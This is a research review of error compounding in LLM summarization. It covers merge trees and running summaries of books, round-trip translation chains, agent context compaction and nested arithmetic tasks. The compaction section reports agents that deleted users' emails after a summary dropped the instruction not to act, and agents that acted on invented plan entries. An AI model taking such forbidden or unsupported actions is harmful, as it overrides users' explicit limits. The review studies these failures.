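The proofreaders marked 353 errors in the merged summaries and 840 in the running ones. Part of that gap is due to length, since the rates imply about 28 sentences per merged summary and 38 per running summary, but the running summaries also had about 1.7 times as many errors per sentence. The merged summaries averaged three or four marked errors each, far fewer than Goyal and colleagues counted in older summaries, even after allowing for that study's three annotators per summary.

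A running summary can be seen as a very deep tree with only one branch. At GPT-4's chunk size of 4,096 tokens, an average book takes about 46 calls, and an event in the first chapter has to be retained through nearly all of them. In a merge tree, the same event passes through only a few. Compounding errors would therefore explain the higher error rate of the running summaries. Chang and colleagues offer another explanation, that updating is harder than merging because the model has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the whole summary.

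They also varied the chunk size for one model, Anthropic's Claude 2. For this they used an automatic score, the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 found no coherence error:

| Method | Chunks of 2,048 tokens | Chunks of 88,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| Running summary | 78.6 | 90.9 |

With the larger chunks, an average book takes about three calls to read instead of 93. The running summary improved by 12 points, as expected if each update adds errors, but the merged summary did not improve. This is close to a fair test of depth because the books and model were the same and the merged summaries were nearly equal in length (523 and 552 tokens). However, the depth of a merge tree grows slowly with the number of chunks, so the smaller chunks probably added only a level or two. The score also doesn't measure whether the summaries were accurate.

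The merged summaries were less detailed, which the coherence scores don't measure. When the proofreaders compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they preferred the running summary for its level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged one in 11%. Overall, they preferred the merged summaries by only 54% to 44%. Some of them chose the running summary even though it was more confusing, because it was more detailed.

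Chang and colleagues examined accuracy only through examples. GPT-4's summary of a multigenerational family novel gives the parentage of one character, Hari, correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. The final call evidently left the conflict unresolved, as happened when the 2021 model's summary had a character die twice.

### Claims checked by people who had read the book

Judging whether a summary is true requires knowing the book, so Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 new works of fiction for pleasure. Five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged each claim against the book and commented on each summary as a whole.

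| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Claims judged faithful | Summaries criticized for omissions | Summaries criticized for chronology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% | 50% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% | 62% |

Kim and colleagues changed the model and the chunk size together, so their figures can't show how much of Claude 3 Opus's accuracy came from merging less. The books averaged 121,000 tokens, and Claude 3 Opus could take most of them in one call, with hardly any merging. GPT-4 Turbo needed only one or two chunks for an average book, yet it was no more accurate than GPT-4, which needed about 60. This suggests that merging didn't add many false claims, but GPT-4 Turbo may have read long inputs poorly enough to cancel the benefit of merging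 less.

The readers' comments suggest that large and small chunks lead to different faults. The two models with large chunks made fewer mistakes about the order of events, which is plausible because a call that covers most of the book also includes the earlier events. But these models tended to dwell on the ending and neglect the beginning. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries had this fault. Chang and colleagues had noticed something similar in Claude 2, which left out the entire first generation of the family in that same novel when it was given large chunks.

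Claude 3 Opus returned no final summary for two of the 26 books. Material from the front and back of these books, such as author biographies, had got into the lower-level summaries, which no longer formed a logical story. In these cases a merge step did respond to bad input. It didn't recover a usable summary, but the failure was easier to notice than a false summary would have been.

The study's annotation costs help explain why researchers have rarely scored the lower levels of a tree. Annotating the final summaries alone cost $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim. With 60 leaves per book, checking every node would cost many times more. Kim and colleagues tried to automate the work, but their best method, which gave Claude 3 Opus the whole book and one claim at a time, was unreliable. Its F1 score for false claims was 0.58, where 1 would mean that it caught every false claim and raised no false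 alarms. About half of the false claims contradicted the book only indirectly, so no single sentence refuted them. Better checkers would make scoring every level much cheaper. *LongNovel* (2026) is a newer benchmark for such checkers, with novel excerpts of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens.

### Whether invented details move up the tree

Sarthi and colleagues (2024), in *RAPTOR*, checked directly for errors that pass from one layer of summaries to the next. Their system groups similar chunks of a text, has GPT-3.5 Turbo summarize each group, and then groups and summarizes the summaries. To answer a question, it searches the original chunks and all the layers of summaries together.

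The team checked 150 nodes from 40 stories by hand and found an invented detail in six of the nodes (4%). One summary, for example, described two characters as sisters, although the text it summarized did not mention this. The team found none of the six details in the nodes above.

This is reassuring, but six cases can't rule out much. If each invented detail had a 39% chance of reaching the next level, all six would still be dropped about one time in 20. The result also doesn't show that any detail was dropped because it was false. Each summary was about 28% as long as the text it condensed. A merge that kept that share of details at random would drop all six about one time in seven, and minor details like these are less likely than most to be kept.

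Sarthi and colleagues also tested how well each layer worked for answering questions. On one story, searching only the original text, only the first-round summaries, or only the second-round summaries gave 58% right answers in each case. Searching all three layers together gave 74%. These percentages fit 11 and 14 right answers out of 19. The second round of summarizing did not visibly reduce accuracy here, but a difference of two or three questions on one story would mean little in either direction.

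On NarrativeQA, the collection that OpenAI had used, searching the original chunks alone gave an overlap of 29.3 with the reference answers, and adding the summaries to the search raised it to 30.9. This system keeps the original chunks alongside the summaries, so a detail lost in merging is still available to the final call.

### Merging against a single pass

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, compared merging with a single pass by the same model. They used the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which have a context window of 128,000 tokens. The documents were 151 sets of US federal court papers and 194 recent books, all longer than 100,000 tokens. Chunks were 8,000 tokens long, and each merge step could take in at most 8,000 tokens. An average document therefore had 17 to 20 leaves, with probably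 no more than two rounds of merging above them.

Two of their measures matter most here. AlignScore uses a trained model to estimate how well the source text supports the summary, so invented content should lower it. For PRISMA, a language model breaks both the summary and an expert's summary into single facts and measures how closely the two sets agree. Omissions lower this score, as do facts the expert's summary doesn't support, even true ones.

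| Model and documents | AlignScore, single pass | AlignScore, merging | PRISMA, single pass | PRISMA, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, legal | 79.3 | 72.9 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| 8B, books | 60.7 | 55.8 | 33.2 | 37.8 |
| 70B, legal | 77.6 | 76.3 | 41.5 | 48.2 |
| 70B, books | 57.9 | 57.8 | 35.2 | 42.2 |

Merging has the lower AlignScore in all four cases, by 5 to 6 points for the small model but only 1.3 and 0.1 for the large one. If merging does add false statements, a better model seems to add fewer, as one would expect when the error rate per step falls.

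Even the small model's loss is open to doubt. On SummaC, another measure of how well the source supports a summary, merging and the single pass scored within one point of each other in all four cases. The loss on AlignScore mostly disappeared when Ou and Lapata prompted the model to label each sentence of a summary with the passage it came from. They removed the labels before merging, and the merge steps still had no access to the source. With this change, merging scored higher than the single pass in three of the four cases and 1.6 points lower in the fourth, so the loss is probably not inherent to merging.

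On PRISMA, merging scored 3 to 7 points higher everywhere. But for the single pass, Ou and Lapata cut each input to fit the context window, so its summaries couldn't include facts from the text that was cut. The legal files averaged 156,000 tokens and must have lost at least 25,000 tokens each on average, and some of the books lost text as well. AlignScore doesn't penalize these omissions, since statements about the remaining text can all be true. The PRISMA result is therefore good evidence that merging beats discarding part of the document, but weak evidence about how merging compares with a single pass over a document that fits.

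Ou and Lapata also checked the 70B model's summaries of one book by hand, the romance *Things We Hide from the Light*, claim by claim:

| Method | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Plain merging | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Merging with extracted support | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Merging with extracted passages only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

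Plain merging and the single pass were equally accurate on this book. The accuracy figures are consistent with 13 correct claims out of 22 for plain merging and 16 out of 22 for the best method, so the two may differ by only three claims.

Ou and Lapata write that recursive merging "can amplify LLM hallucinations", meaning that invented content can grow as it passes through successive levels of summary. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they scored only the final summaries and an invented statement could have entered at any level.

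Other work suggests that some errors in a final summary have little to do with the tree. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that the last part of a long summary is the least faithful for nearly all the models tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, this held with source texts as short as 1,000 tokens, which need no merging. Upper merges also don't seem to be less faithful just because they make broader statements. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found little difference in faithfulness between summary sentences about broad points and those about details. Sentences that matched none of the text's key facts were much less reliable.

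### Source passages in the merge step

Ou and Lapata also tried giving merge steps passages from the source, in two ways.

With "replace", the program replaces each intermediate summary with a selection of source passages of about the same length. The next call works from the author's own words, so no statement invented in an earlier summary can reach it. With "support", the merge step receives both the summaries and the passages. The prompt tells the model to take the gist from the summaries and to use the passages "for proofreading only".

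The passages were chosen in one of three ways: a separate extraction model picked the most important sentences, a search program used the summary as a query, or the summarizer cited the passages it had used and the program kept those with the most citations. At higher levels, the program selected only from passages already chosen at lower levels, so the merge steps could not recover a clue that the first selection had missed, just as in plain merging.

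"Replace" gave mixed results, although it should be the better method if inherited errors are the main problem. It raised AlignScore, by as much as 21 points for the 70B model on books, but its PRISMA scores on books were about 20 points below those of "support" for the same model. It also had the lowest share of correct claims in the check of the single book. Ou and Lapata read the summaries and found that "replace" favoured side matters such as casual dialogue and scene descriptions. A source passage covers one event, while a summary of the same length covers several. Allowing 32,000 tokens of passages per merge instead of 8,000 raised the 8B model's PRISMA score on books from 23.3 to 27.9, still well below the 38.4 that the same search method achieved with "support".

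On books, the 70B model's AlignScore was slightly higher with extracted passages only (59.7) than with extracted support (58.5), but the hand check showed a large difference in the opposite direction. AlignScore may reward a summary for staying close to the source's wording. This disagreement is another reason to be careful with the AlignScore comparison between merging and a single pass.

"Support" with extracted sentences was the best method overall. Compared with plain merging, it raised PRISMA by 1.4 to 3.4 points. The breakdown of that score is surprising:

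| Model and documents | Precision, plain merging | Precision, extracted support | Recall, plain merging | Recall, extracted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, legal | 55.1 | 56.3 | 38.8 | 41.1 |
| 8B, books | 61.5 | 56.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |
| 70B, legal | 57.5 | 57.8 | 41.5 | 43.7 |
| 70B, books | 59.4 | 57.2 | 32.7 | 37.9 |

Precision is the share of the summary's facts that the expert's summary supports, and recall is the share of the expert's facts that appear in the model's summary. Recall rose every time, but precision barely moved on legal files and fell on books, even though proofreading should mainly raise precision. The passages seem to have helped the model restore missing facts more than correct false ones, despite the prompt's instructions. Some of the lost precision may come from true facts that the expert left out. Access to the source appears to reduce lost context, but there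 is much less evidence that it helps the model recover from errors.

Another approach is to make the text easier to summarize before splitting it. *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) first has a model turn dialogue into description, which might prevent some of the confusion between characters that OpenAI's labelers complained about. Although this step adds a layer of model calls at the bottom, Kim and Kim report scores up to 30% higher than earlier systems on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning to a human summary. Their pipeline also changes how it handles chunks and controls length, so the gain can't be attributed to this step alone.

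### Long documents in one call

Models with context windows of up to a million tokens can read most books whole, so they don't need the truncation in Ou and Lapata's test, but their summaries still leave things out. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) tested 12 models on 100 civil rights cases, 20 at each of five lengths from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They compared each summary with one by a legal expert, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought.

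The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3, although its prompt contained the definitions of the checklist items. For ten of the 12 models, precision was at least ten points higher than recall, so they left things out more than they made things up. Scores tended to fall as cases got longer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from 57.9 at 32,000 tokens to 47.3 at 512,000, well within its window of a million. GPT-5's score instead rose from 52.6 to 55.4, even though the longest cases had to be cut to fit its window of 400,000 tokens. Longer cases, like longer books, may also be harder to summarize for reasons other than length.

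When Dou and colleagues had models work through the documents chunk by chunk, collecting checklist items as they went, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the top models' summaries. Some of this gain must come from the looser limit on length rather than from splitting, because a list of extracted items can grow as long as it needs to, while a summary has to leave things out. The models were also told exactly what to look for in each call, which had helped in Wu and colleagues' small trial too.

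It can be hard to tell whether a model summarizing a famous book has used the text at all. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. The full-text summaries were better overall, but those from memory often won for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. *Hamlet* is short, so length can't be the whole reason. Language models judged the summaries, without experts to check them, and may have favoured summaries like those they had seen in training.

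The closest comparison between a single pass and merging, when everything fits in the context window, comes from question answering. Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *SPD-RAG*, using 102 questions about sets of financial reports or academic papers, each set 200,000 to 250,000 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0 out of 100 with all the documents in one call. When a separate agent searched each document and one final call merged the findings, the score was 58.1.

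The ten-point loss can't be attributed to merging alone, because the agents also ran on the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and searched their documents for relevant chunks instead of reading them in full. Akay and colleagues built their system to merge over several levels, but the findings always fit into one call, so the extra levels never ran. The split version cost 38% as much as the single pass, a saving that many users would consider worth the lower score.

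## One text rewritten many times

Chains of rewriting can show the effect of repetition on its own, which the book experiments couldn't. A model rewrites a text, then rewrites its own version, and so on, while the starting text stays the same. If each step lost the same share of the remaining facts, accuracy would fall towards zero unless later steps recovered some of the lost ones. Researchers have found that accuracy sometimes keeps falling and sometimes levels off, but the levelling off seems to have had little to do with recovery.

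### Translation there and back

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate English passages into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 passages of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the facts in the English versions against the original passage. The resulting FActScore is the share of a version's facts that the original supports, so it does not measure omissions.

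How fast scores fell depended heavily on the intermediate language. They fell slowly with French, German and Dutch, and fastest with Thai. On news articles, the average slope for Llama was −0.004 with French and −0.018 with Thai, and for Mistral −0.007 and −0.038. These slopes are useful for ranking the chains, but they can't be average losses per round over the whole chain, because losing 0.038 each round would reduce the score to zero in 27 rounds.

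One of the Thai chains starts with a lorry driver who is fined after his load of slabs falls off and wrecks a passing car worth £50,000. By round 10, a bus is fined $50,000 because a large rock fell from it. By round 50, the bus receives compensation because a rock hit it, and there has been an explosion. By round 100, the bus has become a small car. All of these versions read fluently, so the round-10 text gave the next call no sign that the bus had been a lorry.

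In another test, each round translated the text through both French and Thai, with Llama or Mistral picked at random for each translation. The score was 0.063 after 10 rounds and 0.04 after 100. If the score had kept falling at the average rate of the first 10 rounds, it would have been about one in a trillion after 100, so the curve levels off. But at 0.04, only one fact in 25 still matches the original, so recovery is unlikely to explain the leveling off. Perhaps a few very general statements survive any number of translations, or the judge accepts a few facts by mistake.

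Mohamed and colleagues ran chains of rephrasing in English on 30 news articles, and the results look more like loss at a constant rate. The wording changed quickly, while the facts disappeared more steadily, and their loss had not clearly levelled off by round 100.

Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, affected whether the score kept falling. With Llama and French, the score slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady at a temperature close to zero, but it kept falling at a temperature of 1. This is probably because a model with no randomness always translates the same text in the same way. Once a round returns exactly the text it received, every later round will do the same, so the chain adds no new errors but keeps the earlier ones.

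The printed examples also show that a text can lose information without becoming false. One article reports that the European football body UEFA fined the English and Irish associations after crowds booed the national anthems before a match. After 100 rounds at a temperature near zero, the text still included the booing. At a temperature of 1, it said the associations had "been sanctioned" over "incidents" before the match. This version is vaguer but still true, so a measure like FActScore would hardly penalize it.

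Stricter prompts also helped. The model preserved the most facts under the strictest of three prompts, which told it not to add, omit or modify any detail. A summarizer can't follow that instruction because it has to omit details.

### Drift towards a typical text

Errors in a chain need not be random. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B. They ran five chains from each of 20 human-written texts. They told the models to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not whether the facts stayed the same.

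They were looking for attractors, which are values that texts approach wherever they start. For each combination of model, task and property, they fitted a straight line to predict the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

final = *I* + *s* × initial.

If *s* is 1 and *I* is 0, the chain preserves the property perfectly. If *s* is 0, the final value doesn't depend on the original. If *s* is between 0 and 1, running one chain after another brings the value ever closer to *I*/(1 − *s*), and 1 − *s* measures how strongly the value is pulled toward that limit. The formula with recovery has the same form, but its limit is a level of accuracy, while the limit here is the value that the model's rewrites tend toward.

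Every combination had such a limit. The pull toward it was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity fell almost to zero within a few steps, while rephrasing largely preserved positivity. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, and GPT-4o-mini made them longer. In a further test with Llama 3 8B, a higher temperature strengthened the pull for rephrasing and taking inspiration but not for continuing, perhaps because continuing already left the model so much freedom.

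When repeated rewriting pulls text in one direction, errors are hard to predict from a single step. Asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B at first wrote less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. An error rate measured on human-written text may therefore be a poor guide to a model's errors on its own output, which it works from in every merge.

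### Agents that summarize their own history

An agent is a model that works through a long task in many calls, using tools such as a code editor, with the record of its work in its context window. When the record gets too long, a model summarizes it, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Repeated compaction produces a running summary, like those Chang and colleagues tested on books.

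*ConCise* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect early facts to decay. If a fact never turns up again after the model first summarizes it, later rewrites can lose information about it but can't add any. The argument doesn't show how quickly this loss happens. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), a formal analysis, covers only one compaction at a time, although it notes that agents compact many times in a session.

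Two experiments measured the loss over several rounds. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) scattered 20 project decisions through a conversation of 88 turns, mentioning each decision once in passing. The decisions included a client's veto on the database Redis and a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. They then had Claude summarize the conversation, added more work, and had Claude summarize again.

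Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used real agent runs in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The agents had to rebuild a command-line program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. A second model checked which rules each summary still included. The last column below shows what would remain if every round lost the same share as the first.

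| Experiment | Rounds of compaction | Kept | Kept at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahn and Chana | 1 | 91% | 91% |
| | 2 | 62% | 83% |
| | 3 | 46% | 75% |
| Salle and colleagues | 1 | 69% | 69% |
| | 10 | 36% | 3% |
| | 15 | 20% | 0.4% |
| | 30 | 12% | under 0.01% |

The two experiments depart from a constant rate in opposite directions. In Zahn and Chana's test, the first round cut the text ninefold and lost no decision completely, though it garbled a few. The second round roughly doubled the total compression and lost 37% of the decisions. One possible reason is that a conversation contains a lot of padding, which the first summary can remove with little loss, and almost everything left is worth keeping. The upper merges of a book tree also work on text that is already dense, so they might lose more than their compression ratio suggests.

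The paper promotes a rival way of storing facts, and one of its other results is hard to believe. Claude correctly answered 8 of 20 questions (40%) about a list of 2,000 facts from a summary of about 3,000 characters. If the summary had preserved 40% of the whole list, it would have had fewer than four characters for each preserved fact.

The curve from Salle and colleagues is flatter than a constant rate of loss predicts, but it combines three models that omit rules at very different rates. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules in each summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Combining models that lose rules at different rates flattens the curve, even if each model's own rate is constant. The GPT models also compacted far more often than Claude, so the later points come mostly from the GPT models, which omit more rules,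 and few runs lasted beyond 28 rounds.

Some of the rise with repetition is probably still real. If each model dropped as many rules in its first summary as in its later ones, and all three models contributed equally, the first summaries would lack about 1.67 rules on average, but they lacked only 0.92. Salle and colleagues say the rise occurs because a later summary can't include a rule that an earlier one has lost.

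### What disappears and what it costs

The summarizing prompt in that experiment included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep the information they need to continue the task and drop the information they need only to continue it correctly. Their study of 44 real coding sessions fits this explanation. After one compaction, the summaries had lost 6% of the users' requests about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone.

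*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measured one round of compaction and found that, on average, only 17% of the inserted constraints survived. In one test, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the constraint.

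Summaries lost a much larger share of constraints when the text was longer. In one collection of agent sessions, summaries kept up to about 90% of constraints when the history was 10,000 tokens long and far fewer when it was 100,000, although the summaries were about equally long. This suggests compacting early, but that means compacting more often. If a constraint had a 90% chance of surviving each of ten short rounds, it would survive all ten 35% of the time. In a single round at 100,000 tokens, one of the better open models kept 36% of constraints. The two approaches might therefore preserve a similar share, though Wang and colleagues did not test repeated rounds.

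Losing rules doesn't necessarily lower the score on a task. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which changed the number of compactions but not the task. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest, with similar scores. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at the lowest threshold on one benchmark, where agents had to reproduce research papers. It scored 0.38 there, with an average of 28 compactions across the benchmarks, and about 0.60 at the higher thresholds. The agents could recover much of what the summaries had lost by rereading the files where their work was saved, but those files didn't contain the rules.

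One remedy is to keep the full history where the agent can search it. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that an agent with summaries of limited size must eventually forget some results in a growing series of coin tosses, but can look them up if it has a complete record. Salle and colleagues saved the history to a file before each compaction, but this didn't improve the scores, perhaps because the agents' own files already contained what these tasks required. Wang and colleagues had more success with preserving constraints. A small model compiled a separate list of them from the user's messages, and a program added the list to the summary. This retained over 90% of the constraints. The list should also remain intact over many rounds, since no later summary rewrites it.

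### Invented plans

Summaries can also gain content that has no source. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries from agents doing everyday tasks in simulated apps. They looked for entries that neither the apps' output nor the previous summary supported. Recorded names and values were nearly always supported, but about two-thirds of the entries on open tasks were not.

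The first summary in a run contained an average of 4.3 unsupported entries about decisions and open tasks, the second 3.9, and later ones 3.8. Only about a fifth of these entries reappeared in the next summary, and 5% were still there three summaries later. The flat count is weaker evidence against accumulation than it looks, because an invention copied from the previous summary counts as supported. But most inventions disappear after one round, so they can't accumulate much. RAPTOR likewise reports no invented detail that moved up a level, though its sample was much smaller.

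A short-lived error can still do damage if the agent acts on it. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed the next step as sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found. Min and Chen traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that followed a specific summary entry, and 25 of those entries were unsupported or contradicted by the apps' output.

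### From chains to trees

An event in an average book passes through about four calls in OpenAI's trees, so the first few rounds of a chain are more relevant than the hundredth. Even those rounds are only a rough guide, because a translation can keep the length of the original, while a merge has to cut its input to a fraction of its length. Translation chains therefore leave out much of the loss that summarizing causes.

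A chain also has no merge step, so no sibling summary can supply a lost fact or contradict a false one. But siblings in a tree must share the limited space of the merged summary, so a tree might drop a fact that a chain would keep.

Wang and colleagues' results give some idea of how much repetition can help. One of their simplest methods keeps only the last five turns of a session. It retained at most 0.4% of the constraints they had inserted at the start, but 17.5% when the constraints came from real software tasks, because some agents had restated them while working.

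## Nested calculations with a known right answer

A program can check every step of a nested calculation such as 2 × (4 − 1 × (2 − 4)) = 12, whereas judges can disagree about a summary. A program can also generate problems with exactly two, three or four nested steps. Researchers can therefore compare measured accuracy with the compounding formulas more closely using calculations than using books, although merging summaries is a different task and will have different error rates.

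### GPT-3 on nested arithmetic

In an early test, EleutherAI, a grassroots AI research group, gave GPT-3 expressions with nested brackets. In one condition, the model wrote only the final answer. In another, it followed ten worked examples in the prompt and rewrote the expression after each operation until a single number was left. It did this within one call, so the original problem stayed in context at every step, and the test therefore measures how errors compound when no context is lost.

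EleutherAI defines depth as the smallest number of operations that must be done in sequence, but the total number of operations in a problem is probably its depth plus one. EleutherAI roughly equates depth 1 with a task from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper that combines three one-digit numbers, which takes two operations, and the worked examples EleutherAI prints have four operations each.

The predictions below start from the accuracy at depth 1 and assume a constant error rate, either per level or per operation:

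| Depth | Operations | Step by step | Predicted, per level | Predicted, per operation | Direct answer | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66.35% | – | – | 15.40% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 3 | 39.45% | 44% | 54% | 4.40% | 25.75% |
| 3 | 4 | 17.20% | 29% | 44% | 1.60% | 46.25% |

Accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would allow, however the steps are counted. If each operation counts as one step, the error rate per step must have risen from 19% at depth 1 to 27% and then 36%. The percentages are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests 2,000 problems at each depth. With that many problems, the departure from a constant rate is too large to be noise.

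Much of this was due to bad formatting. EleutherAI called a response malformed if it had the wrong number of steps or contained a step that a program couldn't parse, usually because the brackets didn't match. If every malformed response ended in a wrong answer, GPT-3 got 69%, 53% and 32% of the well-formed ones right at depths 1, 2 and 3. Starting from 69%, a constant loss per level gives 48% and 34% at depths 2 and 3, which is fairly close. A constant loss per operation gives 58% and 48%, which is still much too high at depth 3.

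GPT-3 had to copy out the rest of the expression at every step, which explains the format errors. A deeper problem has more steps, and its early steps are longer, with more brackets that the model could drop. A program that stored the expression and sent the model one operation at a time would have avoided most of these errors.

EleutherAI also reports "mistakes", the share of incorrect steps in the well-formed responses: 33.78%, 59.28% and 79.61%. It introduced this measure to distinguish responses with many errors from those where one error spreads to the end, which suggests that only new errors count. If so, a response with one mistake in its four steps would score 25%, and EleutherAI writes that responses often contained a single mistake. But the reported figures are higher, and much closer to the shares of wrong final answers (33.65%, 60.55% and 82.80%), which makes sense if most errors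 came early and the measure also counted the later steps that inherited them.

EleutherAI took the rise in mistakes as a sign that individual steps had become too hard for GPT-3. If the measure includes inherited errors, the rise can't show this, because inherited errors accumulate in longer chains even when no step gets harder. The accuracy figures are better evidence for the same conclusion.

### Functions that call other functions

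The second task has branches, and GPT-3 worked on it in separate stages of splitting and merging. Each problem defines a function such as *f*(*x*) = 4 × (*x* − 1) + 4 × (*x* + 2), then *g* as a weighted sum of two values of *f*, and *h* as a weighted sum of two values of *g*. To find *h*(1), GPT-3 first wrote down which values of *g* it needed, then which values of *f*, and then computed the results from *f* back up to *h*(1). If evaluating *f* is depth 1, the trees at depths 1, 2 and 3 have one, three and seven nodes.

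| Depth | Nodes | With splitting | Predicted, one path right | Predicted, every node right | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22.0% | – | – | 2.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 5.7% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.002% | 0.0% |

The results are close to the formula for a single path. This is odd, because a right value of *h* normally requires right values at all seven nodes. That requirement predicts one success in 40,000 at depth 3, and GPT-3 managed about one in 110. (The last figure is rough, since 0.9% was probably nine problems out of 1,000.)

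Shared errors could explain the close fit. All four evaluations of *f* in a tree use the same coefficients, and some coefficients are much easier than others. Suppose GPT-3 could always handle 22% of functions and never the rest. A problem would then have one chance to fail for each function, however many times the tree called it, and accuracy would be 22%, 4.8% and 1.1%, the same as for a single path. GPT-3's performance surely didn't divide this neatly, but treating every node as a separate chance to fail can badly underestimate reliability when the nodes are nearly identical. Some may even have been exact copies, since one of EleutherAI's examples defines *h* using the same value of *g* twice.

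The prompts may also have lowered all of these figures. One worked example of merging starts from "f(5) = 5" but then uses 44, the correct value of *f*(5), without explaining the change. The other two examples that merge sub-answers make the same kind of switch with different numbers. If GPT-3 saw the examples in this form, it learned from them to replace a sub-answer with an unexplained number, so the figures are not a fair test of merging.

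### Inherited errors and new ones

*Faith and Fate* separates new errors from inherited ones. The researchers had GPT-4 and a fine-tuned GPT-3 write out every step of three kinds of problem: long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without using two adjacent ones. They then compared each step with the correct one and grouped the results by layer, which is the length of the longest chain of steps leading to that step.

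In the first layers, almost every node was fully correct, meaning that the node and everything it depended on were right. In later layers, the share of fully correct nodes fell steeply towards zero, and propagation errors (correct steps from wrong inputs) usually outnumbered local errors (wrong steps from correct inputs). The team concluded that the models could carry out single steps but failed to plan and combine them.

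Ordinary compounding of errors would produce much the same pattern. With a step error rate of 10% and no recovery, the fifth step in a chain would make a new error on correct inputs in 7% of cases and do correct work on a wrong input in 31%. The share of fully correct nodes also falls partly by definition, because a step that depends on an earlier error cannot count as fully correct, even if it gives the right value.

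Restoration errors, where a faulty step yields the correct value, were common in the logic puzzles and the list problems. At least one input to such a step was nearly always wrong, since applying the right operation to right inputs would have been a correct step. So these cases are recoveries, although the team thought they came from memorized answers. They fit poorly with the paper's assumption that recovery is much rarer than error.

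The category also misses some recoveries. Suppose a step picks the larger of 7 and 3, but the 3 should have been a 2. The step still gives the right answer, 7, yet under the team's definitions this counts as a propagation error.

The training results are further evidence against a constant step error rate. After training on written-out solutions, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but it failed on larger ones. At a constant error rate, a model that solves 99% of problems at one size should still solve about 98% at twice the size, so the steps must have become less reliable when the whole problem was larger than those it had practised. Splitting the task might prevent this, because each call in a tree can handle a problem of familiar size.

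### Splitting, solving and merging in separate calls

A more recent experiment is closer to a working task tree. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025), Meta's Llama 3 70B itself decided how to split a problem, solved the parts and merged the results. The main task was to take the letter at a given position in each word of a list and join the letters. The researchers scored both the individual calls and the final answers, on 100 problems for each list length.

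The table shows the harder of two settings, where the worked examples in the prompt came from other kinds of task. The model split every problem correctly in this setting. The team reported the number of calls but not the shapes of the trees, so the prediction assumes that each split made two parts. The prediction is a range where more than one tree fits the number of calls.

| Words | Calls per problem | Leaves right | Merges right | Whole right, predicted | Whole right, measured |
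|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 97% | 96% | 90% | 93% |
| 10 | 4 | 93% | 99% | 86% | 85% |
| 20 | 10 | 92% | 96% | 63–72% | 71% |
| 50 | 17 | 92% | 93% | 42–49% | 42% |
| 70 | 26 | 93% | 85% | 14–23% | 28% |
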